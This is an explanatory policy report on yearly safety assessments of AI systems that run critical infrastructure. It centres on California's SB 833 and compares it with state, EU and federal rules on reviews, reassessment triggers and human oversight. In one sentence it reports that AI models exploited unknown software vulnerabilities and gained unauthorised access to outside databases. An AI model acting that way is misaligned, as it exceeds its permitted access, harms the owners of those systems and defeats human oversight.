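# Annual safety assessments of deployed AI systems: what they should evaluate, including mass-casualty and large property-damage risks

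## What is an annual safety assessment of a deployed AI system?

An annual safety assessment of a deployed AI system is a yearly review in which the organisation responsible for the system checks whether the system follows the rules that apply to it, works safely, and could contribute to mass casualties or very large property damage, which are together called catastrophic risk. The review also covers ordinary faults. "Deployed" means that people already rely on the system for real work, such as timing traffic signals or spotting wildfires.

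The clearest legal model is California Senate Bill 833 (SB 833), which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. It would have required an annual assessment from state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, meaning power, water, transport and other services whose failure would endanger the public. The bill passed the state Senate with no votes against it but died in an Assembly committee in August 2026, so no agency has had to carry out the assessment. Its text still specifies who should do the review, which systems it should cover and what it should look for.

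### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

An AI model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. *SB 833* (2025), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes training as repeatedly adjusting numerical weights until the model's predictions come as close as possible to actual outcomes. An AI system is the model together with the software, data, equipment, people and procedures through which someone uses it. For example, ChatGPT is a system built around the model GPT-4, as the same committee explains in its analysis of a later bill, *SB 1106* (2026).

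The distinction matters because the same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), a Californian news organisation's page on the bill, includes two legislative analyses that discuss an AI tool at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which finds and summarises technical documents for workers. The head of Atomic Canyon, the start-up that supplies the tool, wanted its role to stay simple and low-stakes, and did not want AI running the plant. If someone connected the same model to the plant's controls, the danger would be very different, even though the model's weights would be the same. A safety assessment therefore has to examine the whole system where it is used.

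An operator is the organisation that runs an AI system in its own work, such as the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) at Diablo Canyon. A developer trains an AI model and supplies it to others or uses it itself. SB 833 put the duty to assess on operators. An operator knows its equipment, its staff and what happens when a tool fails, but it may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

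### Other kinds of review

A pre-release test takes place before anyone depends on the system. California's agencies already do a similar review on paper for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They complete the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) and submit it through the department's process for new technology, filling in a second part for systems they rate as moderate or high risk. Reviewers at this stage have to predict how the system will behave in use, whereas an annual assessment can draw on a year of operation, including near misses and unplanned changes.

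An annual safety assessment is done every year, even when nothing has gone wrong, and it has to consider accidents that have not happened yet. An incident report describes a single event after it has happened, usually within a deadline of hours or days. The largest AI developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, under the state's frontier AI law, which is quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

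In an external audit, an independent party examines the system or the organisation and reports whether it met stated criteria. In an annual assessment of the SB 833 type, the organisation examines itself, and SB 833 did not provide for an external audit. An internal assessment is cheaper and better informed than an external audit, but easier to skew.

A safety regime can combine several of these reviews. The first version of SB 1011, McNerney's later bill for gas and electric utilities, did so. According to the summary on GovBuddy's legislative tracking page *SB 1011* (2026), utilities would have run each high-risk system in a staging mode before full deployment, reported incidents as they occurred, monitored the systems continuously and submitted annual reports.

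### Which agencies and systems SB 833 covered

AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, holds the final text of SB 833, dated 17 July 2025 (*California SB 833*, 2025). The bill counted any state agency as an operator if it runs, manages, oversees or controls access to critical infrastructure. A "covered AI system" was any AI system or automated decision system that an operator uses for one of those purposes. An automated decision system was a computational process that issues a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement in a matter that materially affects people. The definition excluded spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, login management tools and calculators.

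Critical infrastructure meant systems or assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on public health, safety or economic security. The text listed 16 sectors as examples, including dams, nuclear materials, financial services and food.

The word "operator" limited that broad list to systems that state agencies used themselves. Several of the examples that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave of AI in infrastructure would therefore have fallen outside the bill. Private utilities use AI to reduce wildfire risk, and telephone companies use it to predict network outages. A state commission oversees both industries, but the tools belong to the companies. The Diablo Canyon tool that the Senate's staff discussed at length would not have been covered either, because PG&E is a private company. Better candidates were the AI-powered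 traffic signals that Caltrans, the state transport department, has placed in pilot corridors, and the computer vision that CAL FIRE, the state fire department, uses to identify wildfires.

The bill's definition of infrastructure may contain a drafting slip. The committee's draft of the amendments counted an asset as critical if its incapacity, "unintended use" or destruction would be debilitating. The printed bill instead has "but not unintended use", which reverses the sense. In *SB 833* (2025), an analysis written a month later, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations still described the bill as if unintended use were included. The exclusion would have mattered for an asset that is dangerous mainly when someone misuses it.

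### Human oversight and its exception

The core requirement of SB 833 was that each agency with a covered AI system set up a human oversight mechanism by 1 July 2026. Such a mechanism lets people monitor a system and approve, correct or stop its actions. It had to ensure that a human watched the system in real time, and checked and approved each plan or action the system proposed before it took effect.

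The second duty had an exception. If the agency's oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, the agency instead had to review the system's actions periodically to ensure they were accurate and reliable. It still had to monitor the system in real time.

The Caltrans signals, which use live traffic data to adjust their timing, show how this might have worked. Under the general rule, an employee would have had to approve each adjustment before the lights changed, which would defeat the system's purpose. The oversight staff would almost certainly have used the exception, and Caltrans would have reviewed the system's past actions periodically instead. SB 833 didn't say how often these reviews should happen, and it left the agency's own staff to judge what was "substantially disruptive". So the fastest systems, which leave a human the least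 time to step in, were also the most likely to run without advance approval. Oversight of those systems would have depended more on the annual assessment.

Every operator also had to designate at least one employee as "oversight personnel". This employee would complete yearly training in AI safety protocols and risk management and then administer the oversight mechanism. The Department of Technology would develop the training.

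### The four parts of the annual assessment

The same oversight personnel had to assess the agency's covered AI systems each year. The assessment had to do four things:

1. evaluate whether the agency complied with the bill's own requirements;
2. evaluate the performance and safety of the systems;
3. identify and evaluate potential risks and vulnerabilities in their operation, including any that could lead to mass casualties or to property damage above $500,000;
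4. identify any necessary updates to the human oversight mechanism.

The first part checks whether people have carried out a list of duties, such as whether someone really watches the system, whether approvals take place, and whether the responsible employee has done the training. The second part examines how the system behaves in practice. Both are needed, because an agency could follow every rule while its wildfire detector misses fires. The third part covers events that may never have occurred, and it is much the hardest. The fourth part applies the findings to how people supervise the system. If the assessment shows, for example, that staff approve proposals faster than they can read them, the assessors can propose a change here.

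Having finished, the oversight personnel would send a summary of the findings to the Department of Technology.

The bill prescribed no method for any of the four parts and did not define "mass casualty event". Its final text contained no penalty for skipping the assessment and no requirement to fix the problems it revealed. The person who ran the oversight mechanism would also have judged whether it complied with the law, which would put even a conscientious employee in a difficult position.

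### How the text changed

When it was introduced in February 2025, SB 833 only stated that the legislature intended to pass a later law against AI making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure without human oversight. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025), as amended on 26 March, is the first version that imposes duties. McNerney amended the bill twice more in July.

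| Version | Annual assessment | Sectors named | Exception from oversight | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Three parts; mass casualties, no sum of money | 6 | Existing automated decision systems that a pause for oversight would destabilise | None |
| 7 July 2025 | Three parts; mass casualties, no sum of money | 6 | Same as in March | Within 4 hours to 14 days, depending on severity |
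| 17 July 2025 | Four parts; mass casualties or damage above $500,000 | 16 | Any covered system for which prior approval is substantially disruptive | None |

The March exception applied only to automated decision systems already in use, but it exempted them from the entire oversight duty, including monitoring. The July exception that replaced it was open to any covered system but removed only the requirement for advance approval.

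The bill contained an incident-reporting requirement for only ten days. GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2026) still shows the deleted clauses from the 7 July version, which defined an "AI adverse event" to include a death, a serious injury, a significant disruption of infrastructure lasting more than an hour, a financial loss above $50,000, or a failure that could reasonably lead to mass casualties. An event that posed a continuing urgent threat to public health or safety required a report to the Office of Emergency Services within four hours, and one that involved death or serious injury required a report within 24 hours. The penalty for failing to report was at most $500 for each seven days of delay. Unlike the annual assessment, this requirement applied not only to state agencies but to "any entity" whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure.

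TechNet, a trade association that led the industry opposition, argued that the reports would contain confidential and proprietary data which the state might fail to protect from hackers, and that the bill did not make clear who had to report or when. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that McNerney agreed to remove the reporting system because of such concerns and possible conflicts with related bills, and that this seemed to resolve the opponents' main complaint. The same amendments added the $500,000 figure, the fourth part of the assessment and the designated employee. The committee gave no reason for choosing that sum, which is low compared with the thresholds in state laws for AI developers.

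Under the 7 July version of the bill, the state would have learned of a serious failure through reports within hours or days, and the annual assessment would have added a slower, broader review. The 17 July version removed those reports, which left the yearly summary as the only account of a system's safety that the bill required an agency to send. A failure in the first month of the cycle could then have gone unreported for most of a year.

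### Votes, costs and the end of the bill

SB 833 never lost a recorded committee or floor vote on its merits. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025), a log of roll calls, shows 12–0 in the Senate's Governmental Organization Committee, 6–0 in its Appropriations Committee, 37–0 on the Senate floor on 3 June 2025, and 15–0 in the Assembly's privacy committee on 16 July. (The press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, has 36–0 for the floor vote; the official history has 37.)

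The bill then went to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which weighs what bills cost. The estimates in that Assembly Committee on Appropriations analysis were substantial:

- The Department of Technology expected to need three permanent positions and $1.8 million in the first year, then $1.5 million a year, mostly for training and a tracking system.
- The Office of Emergency Services expected to spend about $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that, on six positions, training, software and AI security monitoring tools.
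- CAL FIRE already had humans overseeing its AI tools but could not estimate the cost of the new duties. The committee's staff suggested hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars.
- Across all agencies, the total might reach tens of millions of dollars a year.

Only the first two of these use figures from the agencies concerned, and they total $6.4 million in the first year and $4.1 million a year afterwards. The larger total depends on how many agencies had covered systems and how much work each system would take, and nobody knew either. The Department of Technology's survey was little help. It asked 204 state entities about "high-risk" automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied reported none. The privacy committee found this hard to reconcile with the widespread use of AI in state infrastructure. The definition of "high-risk" may partly explain the result, since it covered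 decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people, for example in housing, credit or criminal justice, and could exclude a program that times traffic signals, even if it was critical to safety.

The estimates also cover everything else in the bill. Staffing a human monitor in real time is likely to cost far more than writing a yearly review, so the tens of millions are a poor guide to the price of the assessment alone. The Department of Technology's estimate had also grown, from about $933,000 a year for the March version, according to the Senate analyses on the CalMatters page.

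On 20 August 2025 the committee placed SB 833 on its suspense file, where costly bills wait for a joint decision. It postponed a hearing set for 29 August. On 13 August 2026 the official history listed the bill as "Held in committee and under submission", which ended its progress in the last month of the two-year session. The deadline for setting up human oversight had passed six weeks earlier. The record doesn't include a reason for the decision. Cost is the most likely one, given the committee's role and that the main industry complaint no longer applied, but this is an inference.

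McNerney had meanwhile tried a narrower approach. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes SB 1011 as his second attempt, after the Assembly held up SB 833. SB 1011 covered the private utilities that the first bill had missed. By May 2026, amendments had removed the annual reports and replaced the bill's detailed duties with an instruction to the state's utilities regulator to write standards by 2028. McNerney moved the bill to the inactive file on 28 May.

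Three days before the committee held SB 833, the California Governor's Office (2026) announced an AI Cyber Defense Program and an AI cybersecurity officer for every state agency. Those measures deal with cyberattacks on essential services, which is a related but different problem, because an agency's own AI system can fail without any attacker.

### SB 896: one analysis for the whole state

California's SB 896, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act of 2024, does require a recurring analysis of AI and mass casualties, but it gives the task to the Office of Emergency Services itself. According to Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65* (2025), an online copy of the provision, the office must "as appropriate" analyse the threats that the use of generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. The full analysis goes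 to the Governor, and a high-level summary goes to the legislature every year.

The office began this work before the law existed. In a signing message of 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) wrote that the office had been studying risks to energy infrastructure with companies that develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI) and had brought power providers together to share information about threats and security strategies. Newsom told the office to do the same for water next, and then for communications.

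An analysis of this kind covers risks that a single agency cannot. The emergency office can notice that several services depend on the same AI supplier, or that outsiders could use generative AI to attack the grid. But it would struggle to find out whether the staff in a particular control room check what their system proposes. SB 896 is also limited to generative AI, while much of the AI in infrastructure is predictive, such as systems that forecast electricity demand or classify camera images. SB 833 covered both generative and predictive AI.

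The March version of SB 833 required an agency's assessment to coincide with any risk analysis the agency had to perform under SB 896. But SB 896 requires that analysis only from the emergency office, so the clause would have had no effect on other agencies, and the final amendments removed it. SB 1106, a 2026 bill, would extend the SB 896 analysis so that its recommendations take account of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It passed the Senate 39–0 and, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), was before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee after amendments in July.

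No summary of the SB 896 analysis appears in the obvious public places. In August 2026, the *Reports to the Legislature* list from California's emergency office, Cal OES, included papers on earthquake warning, cybersecurity spending and emergency calls, but nothing on generative AI and infrastructure. The State of California's *Reports* page on generative AI doesn't list the analysis either. Cal OES may still have delivered a summary, since the law requires it to send one to the legislature but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

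## Who must assess deployed AI systems, and is once a year often enough?

SB 833 would have required operators to assess their AI systems every year. Laws and codes adopted elsewhere mostly place duties on developers, and the yearly duties usually concern a company's written safety policy. None of the laws and codes compared below requires an operator such as a water agency to examine its AI controls each year for ways they could cause a disaster.

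A yearly review is frequent enough for a system that changes little during the year. But if the model, its permissions or its task changes in March, a review the following January comes late, so several regimes add rules for changes made between reviews. The weakness of these rules is that the organisation under review usually decides whether a change triggers them.

### State laws for the largest developers

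California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives these developers three recurring duties, each with its own timetable.

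SB 53 requires the company to review its frontier AI framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The framework is a published document that sets out how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using the model inside the company.

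The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, describes this as a duty to update the framework every year, but a company that reviews its framework and finds nothing to change has complied. The law also lets the company choose its own standards and methods and then requires it to follow them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so a yearly review won't achieve much if the framework is vague.

A large developer must also publish a report by the date it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from that model, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Depending on its releases, a developer may publish several of these reports in a year or none.

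The third duty is to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. This comes closest to a review of a system in use, because a company that uses its own system internally is both developer and operator. However, the duty only requires the company to pass on assessments it has made, and how often it makes them depends on its framework.

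None of these duties extends to how a customer uses a model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the law looks to the developer's release. If a utility connects a six-month-old model to its pumps, the danger may rise sharply, but SB 53 requires no new report from anyone because the developer has neither released nor modified anything.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats California's yearly framework review and release reports almost word for word. It is stricter about the three-monthly summaries, because a company that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whereas in California it only has to tell Cal OES. The office can also write its own rules, including extra reporting requirements,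 so it could ask for more frequent information without a new law.

Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework requirement and its yearly review start on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. A yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires, becomes mandatory on the same day. As in New York, a company needs the state agency's agreement to change the three-month schedule for its summaries. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the bill, already included this condition.

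Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's comparison, calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. That seems right for developers, but it doesn't help the customer with the pumps.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places special obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the market. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these obligations, which apply whether or not a company signs it. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains a 12-month interval and a six-month interval, which apply to different things.

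A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, counting from when it places its model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company has stopped following it. The code is more specific than the American laws about what the assessment must cover. The company has to judge whether its procedures suit the risks, considering how people use its models now and how they are likely to use them over the next 12 months. It also has to list each departure from the framework since the last assessment, explain why it happened, and make a plan if it might happen again. This requirement resembles the compliance part of the SB 833 assessment.

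The six-month interval applies to the Model Report, in which a company justifies its view that a model's risks are acceptable. For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Each update has to rest on a full risk assessment, though the company can reuse any earlier parts that still hold. It can skip the six-monthly update in three cases:

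- the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk identified.

The second exception is odd from an operator's point of view. A customer may keep using a model long after its successor appears. By then the model may no longer be among the developer's most capable, so the six-month rule would no longer cover it. The developer would still have to update the report if it had grounds to think its safety justification had failed.

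The code covers AI models but not AI systems, as its recitals state. Signatories must still consider the software that others may foreseeably build their models into, and must monitor their models inside systems they run themselves. But an electricity company that builds a control system on a signatory's model takes on no duties under the code.

### Operators

The AI Act has separate rules for operators, which it calls "deployers". The strictest of these rules concern high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The European Commission's *Article 26*, as worded in May 2026, requires operators of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee the system, follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason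 to think the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities.

So an operator must monitor the system continuously, but is never required to examine the whole system on a set date. The only annual report the article requires is about the use of AI to identify people from recorded biometric data, such as faces in old footage.

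The European Commission's *Article 27* gives some operators a duty that looks more like an assessment, called a "fundamental rights impact assessment". Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies, private providers of public services and some financial firms must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong. They must update the assessment later if they consider that something has changed. However, the article exempts safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which are among the places where a failure could kill many people.

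These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, follow on 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that operators and suppliers were supposed to rely on.

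In memo M-25-21, of April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, directed US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects when deployed. This category replaced earlier categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, and agencies had 365 days to document that they complied, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

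The safeguards include testing before deployment and impact assessments "before and throughout deployment", according to the National Law Review. An agency must also stop or pause any high-impact use that does not meet the requirements. The only yearly item in that summary is a public inventory of AI uses, not a safety review. Each impact assessment must record when and how the agency will reassess the system, according to Epstein Becker Green's *New Federal Agency Policies and Protocols for Artificial Intelligence Utilization and Procurement*. An agency can therefore choose a long interval, or a short one for a fast-changing system.

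Among state laws, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 comes closest to SB 833's subject. It requires operators to develop a risk management policy after deploying an AI system that controls their critical infrastructure. Like SB 53's framework, the policy describes how to handle risk, and a good one would include regular reviews of the system itself.

| Rule | Who assesses | What it attaches to | When | Applies from |
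|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Framework | Review at least yearly | January 2026 |
| | | New or substantially modified model | By release | |
| | | Developer's internal use | Summaries every 3 months, or on the developer's own schedule | |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same three things | The same, but the state must agree to another summary schedule | January 2027 |
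| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The same three things | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Framework | Every 12 months or sooner | On signing |
| | | Model | Before release, after material changes, and every 6 months for top models | |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Operators of high-risk systems | Running system | Continuous monitoring | December 2027 for infrastructure |
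| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Mostly public bodies and providers of public services; infrastructure exempt | Planned use of a system | Before first use, then when the operator considers it outdated | December 2027 |
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies | High-impact use | Before and throughout deployment, on the agency's schedule | April 2025, with a year to comply |

The yearly deadlines in the table all apply to frameworks and audits of those frameworks, while the duties that apply to running systems have no fixed date. SB 833 would have created a yearly duty that applied to running systems.

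### Why have a fixed date at all?

A review with a fixed date happens even if nobody has noticed a problem. This matters because some kinds of deterioration never cause an incident that would prompt a review. Suppose the staff who approve an AI system's proposals spend 40 seconds on each one in January, 25 in May and 8 in November. The software hasn't changed and no single week looks alarming, but by the end of the year their approval means very little. An assessor who compares this year's average with last year's will see the problem.

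Such comparisons depend on measuring the same things in the same way each time, which is easier on a regular cycle. A regular cycle also makes it easier to see when an agency has missed an assessment. Under SB 833, anyone could have asked an agency's designated employee for the current year's assessment. If an agency must instead assess a system "throughout deployment", it is never clearly late unless it has set a date in its own schedule.

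A proper review takes time from engineers, control-room staff and record keepers, who are often the people who keep the system safe day to day. A small water agency might manage one review a year, but monthly reviews would probably turn into form-filling.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53's mix of yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop that improves on one-off compliance. The design does have that advantage, but the loop runs between the developer and the state and doesn't include a utility that uses the developer's model.

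Twelve months is not necessarily the right interval between assessments. The length of a year is unrelated to how fast AI systems change, and SB 53's text gives no technical reason for choosing it. A yearly cycle suits budgets and legislative calendars, but an 11-month or 15-month cycle would otherwise have the same advantages.

### What happens between reviews

Suppose a water agency reviews its AI system on 1 January each year, and the supplier replaces the underlying model at the start of January, May and September. The review covers only the January version, so for eight months of the year the agency runs versions that nobody there has assessed.

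This example assumes that version 1 was brand new on the day of the review, which makes the uncovered period as short as possible. If the supplier replaces the model every *m* months (with *m* no more than 12), a review on the day of a replacement leaves 12 − *m* months uncovered. If the review falls at a random point in a version's life, that version has *m*/2 months left on average, so an average of 12 − *m*/2 months go uncovered. With a four-month cycle, that average is ten months.

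The obvious answer is to review more often, but the timing turns out to matter more than the number of reviews. For the agency in the example:

| When the agency reviews | Reviews per year | Months on an unassessed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1 | 8 |
| 1 January and 1 July | 2 | 6 |
| The first day of each quarter | 4 | 3 |
| 1 January, then before each replacement | 3 | 0 |

Doubling the number of reviews removes only two of the eight unreviewed months, because the July review takes place two months after version 2 is released and before version 3 is. With quarterly reviews, the April one repeats the review of version 1. Three reviews tied to the replacements cover the whole year and cost less than four on fixed dates, but they have to finish before the new version goes live, so the supplier must give some warning.

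An unassessed version may still be safe. It may fix faults, and much of what a January review examines, such as staff training, manual controls and the emergency plan, may not have changed by May. The EU code allows for this by letting companies keep the parts of an old assessment that still apply. So the problem during the eight months is that the agency can't rely on its test results for the model. How serious this is depends on what the model can do. It should concern an agency that lets the model dose chlorine, but may matter little to one that uses it to summarise manuals.

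A system built on a leading general-purpose model could realistically have its model replaced every four months. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. Operators don't have to adopt every release, and a specialised model that times traffic lights may go years without replacement. A yearly review might well be enough for such a model.

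The EU code's drafters evidently expected the top models to be replaced quickly. They set a six-month interval for reports, asked companies to describe their plans for developing a model further over the next six months, and made an exception for models whose successor was less than a month away. The drafting chairs also cited estimates that within a few years hundreds of models would exceed the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, which only a handful had passed when the act was adopted.

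The threats change too, even if an operator never changes its system. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report, describes striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after SB 53 passed. Over the same period, hypothetical risks became documented ones, as AI models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. An assessor who called an AI-driven break-in a theoretical concern in late 2025 would have had to correct that at the next annual review, and the operator would have been relying on it until then.

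### Changes that should prompt a new review

The usual remedy is to keep the yearly review and add triggers, which are events that require a reassessment before the next fixed date. The EU code has a well-developed set for models. A company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety justification has been "materially undermined", and the code gives examples. Adapted to an operator's system, the main triggers would be:

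- a new model, or further training of the old one;
- new tools or permissions, as when a system that could only recommend opening a valve can now open it;
- a new use, such as taking a flood-forecasting tool and letting it schedule releases from a dam;
- an accident or near miss, including one at another organisation that uses the same or a similar model;
- a drift alarm, which is an automatic warning that the system's inputs or outputs have moved away from their usual pattern;
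- news from outside that makes the old assessment doubtful, such as a better test or a new kind of attack.

A drift alarm needs a reference period and a limit. CAL FIRE, for instance, might record what share of camera images its wildfire detector flags in a normal August, and order a check if the share doubles or halves. The cause could be a real change in fire activity, smoke from a new factory, or a dirty lens, and the alarm doesn't show which, so a person has to investigate.

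Changes in permissions are easy to overlook because the software may stay the same. If a model that recommended when to open a valve is given control of the valve, any test of its accuracy would give the same score as before. But an error that a technician used to catch would now open or close the valve directly.

If every trigger led to a full assessment, operators would soon avoid setting triggers, so the code has a smaller first step. Companies run "lighter-touch" tests at points they choose in advance, which can depend on elapsed time, the computing power used in training or wider user access. They move to broader tests, or the full process, if the results, their monitoring or incident reports show a need. An operator could do the same by rerunning a standard set of test cases after every software update and calling in the full assessment team only when the answers change.

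If a company deliberately alters a model enough to require a new Model Report, the code also requires it to finish the assessment before putting the altered model on the market. This applies the fourth row of the table above to developers. When a change comes from an accident or gradual drift, it has already happened by the time anyone knows about it, so the code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the assessment.

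### Who decides that a trigger has been met?

In nearly all of these regimes, the assessed party decides whether a change requires a new assessment. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, and has the developer describe in its framework how it decides what is substantial. The EU code depends on what a company has "reasonable grounds to believe" and on whether a change is "material". Under Article 27, an operator updates its assessment when it "considers" that something has changed.

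The assessed party has reasons to decide that nothing has changed enough to require a reassessment. A reassessment costs money, may delay a launch, and could reveal a problem that somebody has to fix. The party may also reach that decision honestly. If a supplier makes ten small updates in a year, each may be too minor to matter, even though the tenth version differs a lot from the first. SB 53 doesn't require developers to consider small changes together.

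Similar judgements determine whether a system faces the stricter rules. In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI uses that help evaluate job applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) presents the memo as an effort to make such uses easier. The office may be right about many of those tools, but it also wanted agencies to use them. The 198 Californian state entities that reported no high-risk systems also had room to interpret the definition they were applying.

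There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with companies, because they know their models far better than any regulator does and a precise trigger in a statute can go out of date. The EU's computing threshold, for example, was meant to single out the most advanced models, but within a year the code's own chairs were warning that it might soon cover hundreds. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53's approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. Whether this works will depend on how much those bodies check.

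An operator can leave less room for judgement by writing down its triggers in advance as facts that anyone could check. "The supplier's version number has changed" and "the system can now send commands to equipment" are harder to dispute than "a material change to the model". The EU code partly does this by requiring each Model Report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the safety justification would stop holding. If one of them later occurs, the company will find it hard to argue that it doesn't matter, because it has already told the AI Office that it does. The American laws have a weaker version, under which a company that defines "substantially modified" in its published framework must follow its own definition. In New York, a company that doesn't risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

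It also helps if the person who decides isn't the one who wants the launch. One way to satisfy the code is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who has no responsibility for research or products. Small agencies may not have such an executive.

The yearly review can also check whether the triggers for reassessment worked. If the operator records every change during the year, along with who decided whether to reassess and why, the assessor can review those decisions and consider the small changes together. A trigger missed in February would then be found by a January review, 11 months later at most. The EU requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, so an operator could delete February's logs before that review. An operator on a yearly cycle should therefore keep them for well over a year.

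## How does an assessment check compliance, performance and human oversight?

Three of the four parts of SB 833's annual assessment are fairly routine. They cover whether the agency follows the rules, how well its systems perform, and whether its human oversight needs changing. An assessor can check these with records, samples and tests from an ordinary year.

Suppose a water agency runs a reservoir. Its AI system reads the water level, the inflow and the rain forecast, and proposes a gate setting every 15 minutes. An operator in the control room approves or rejects each proposal before the gate moves. That makes 96 proposals a day and 35,040 a year. Opening the gate too far can flood people downstream, and opening it too little can overfill the reservoir.

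The agency won't find a ready-made procedure for assessing this system. At three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment, held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), participants described a lack of standards and were often unsure what to measure (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*). An agency could follow both ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and NIST's risk framework and still measure the wrong things. The ISO standard requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews but lets the organisation decide what to measure, according to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under NIST's framework, organisations should plan periodic reviews, assign responsibility for them and decide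 how often to hold them, according to NIST's comparison of the two documents.

### Turning duties into checks

The compliance part starts with a list of every AI system in use. The IT department's list may miss features that a supplier switched on in an update, or tools that staff use through personal accounts. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the problem of personal accounts and devices. The assessor can compare the list with purchase records, software licences and network traffic, and then ask staff which AI tools they use. For each system, the list should give the version, the supplier, the person responsible and what the system has permission to do.

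Next, the assessor turns each legal duty into a control, meaning a specific action or mechanism that fulfils it. Each control needs a named owner, because otherwise nobody may notice when it lapses, and a record that someone else can check. For the reservoir, three of SB 833's duties might become:

| Duty | Control | Owner | Record | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person monitors the system in real time | A trained operator is at the gate console on every shift | Shift supervisor | Roster and console logins | Compare the two for 30 random shifts |
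| A person approves each proposal before it takes effect | The gate controller refuses any command without an approval | Control engineer | Approval log and gate-position log | Trace gate movements back to approvals; send an unapproved command while the gate is isolated |
| Oversight staff complete yearly training | Console access expires with the training certificate | Training manager | Certificates and account list | Check the dates; ask an operator to take over manually |

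The assessor then takes a random sample of the records, which the owner of the control shouldn't choose. She has to pick gate movements and look for the matching approvals, because starting from 300 approvals would never lead her to a movement that nobody approved.

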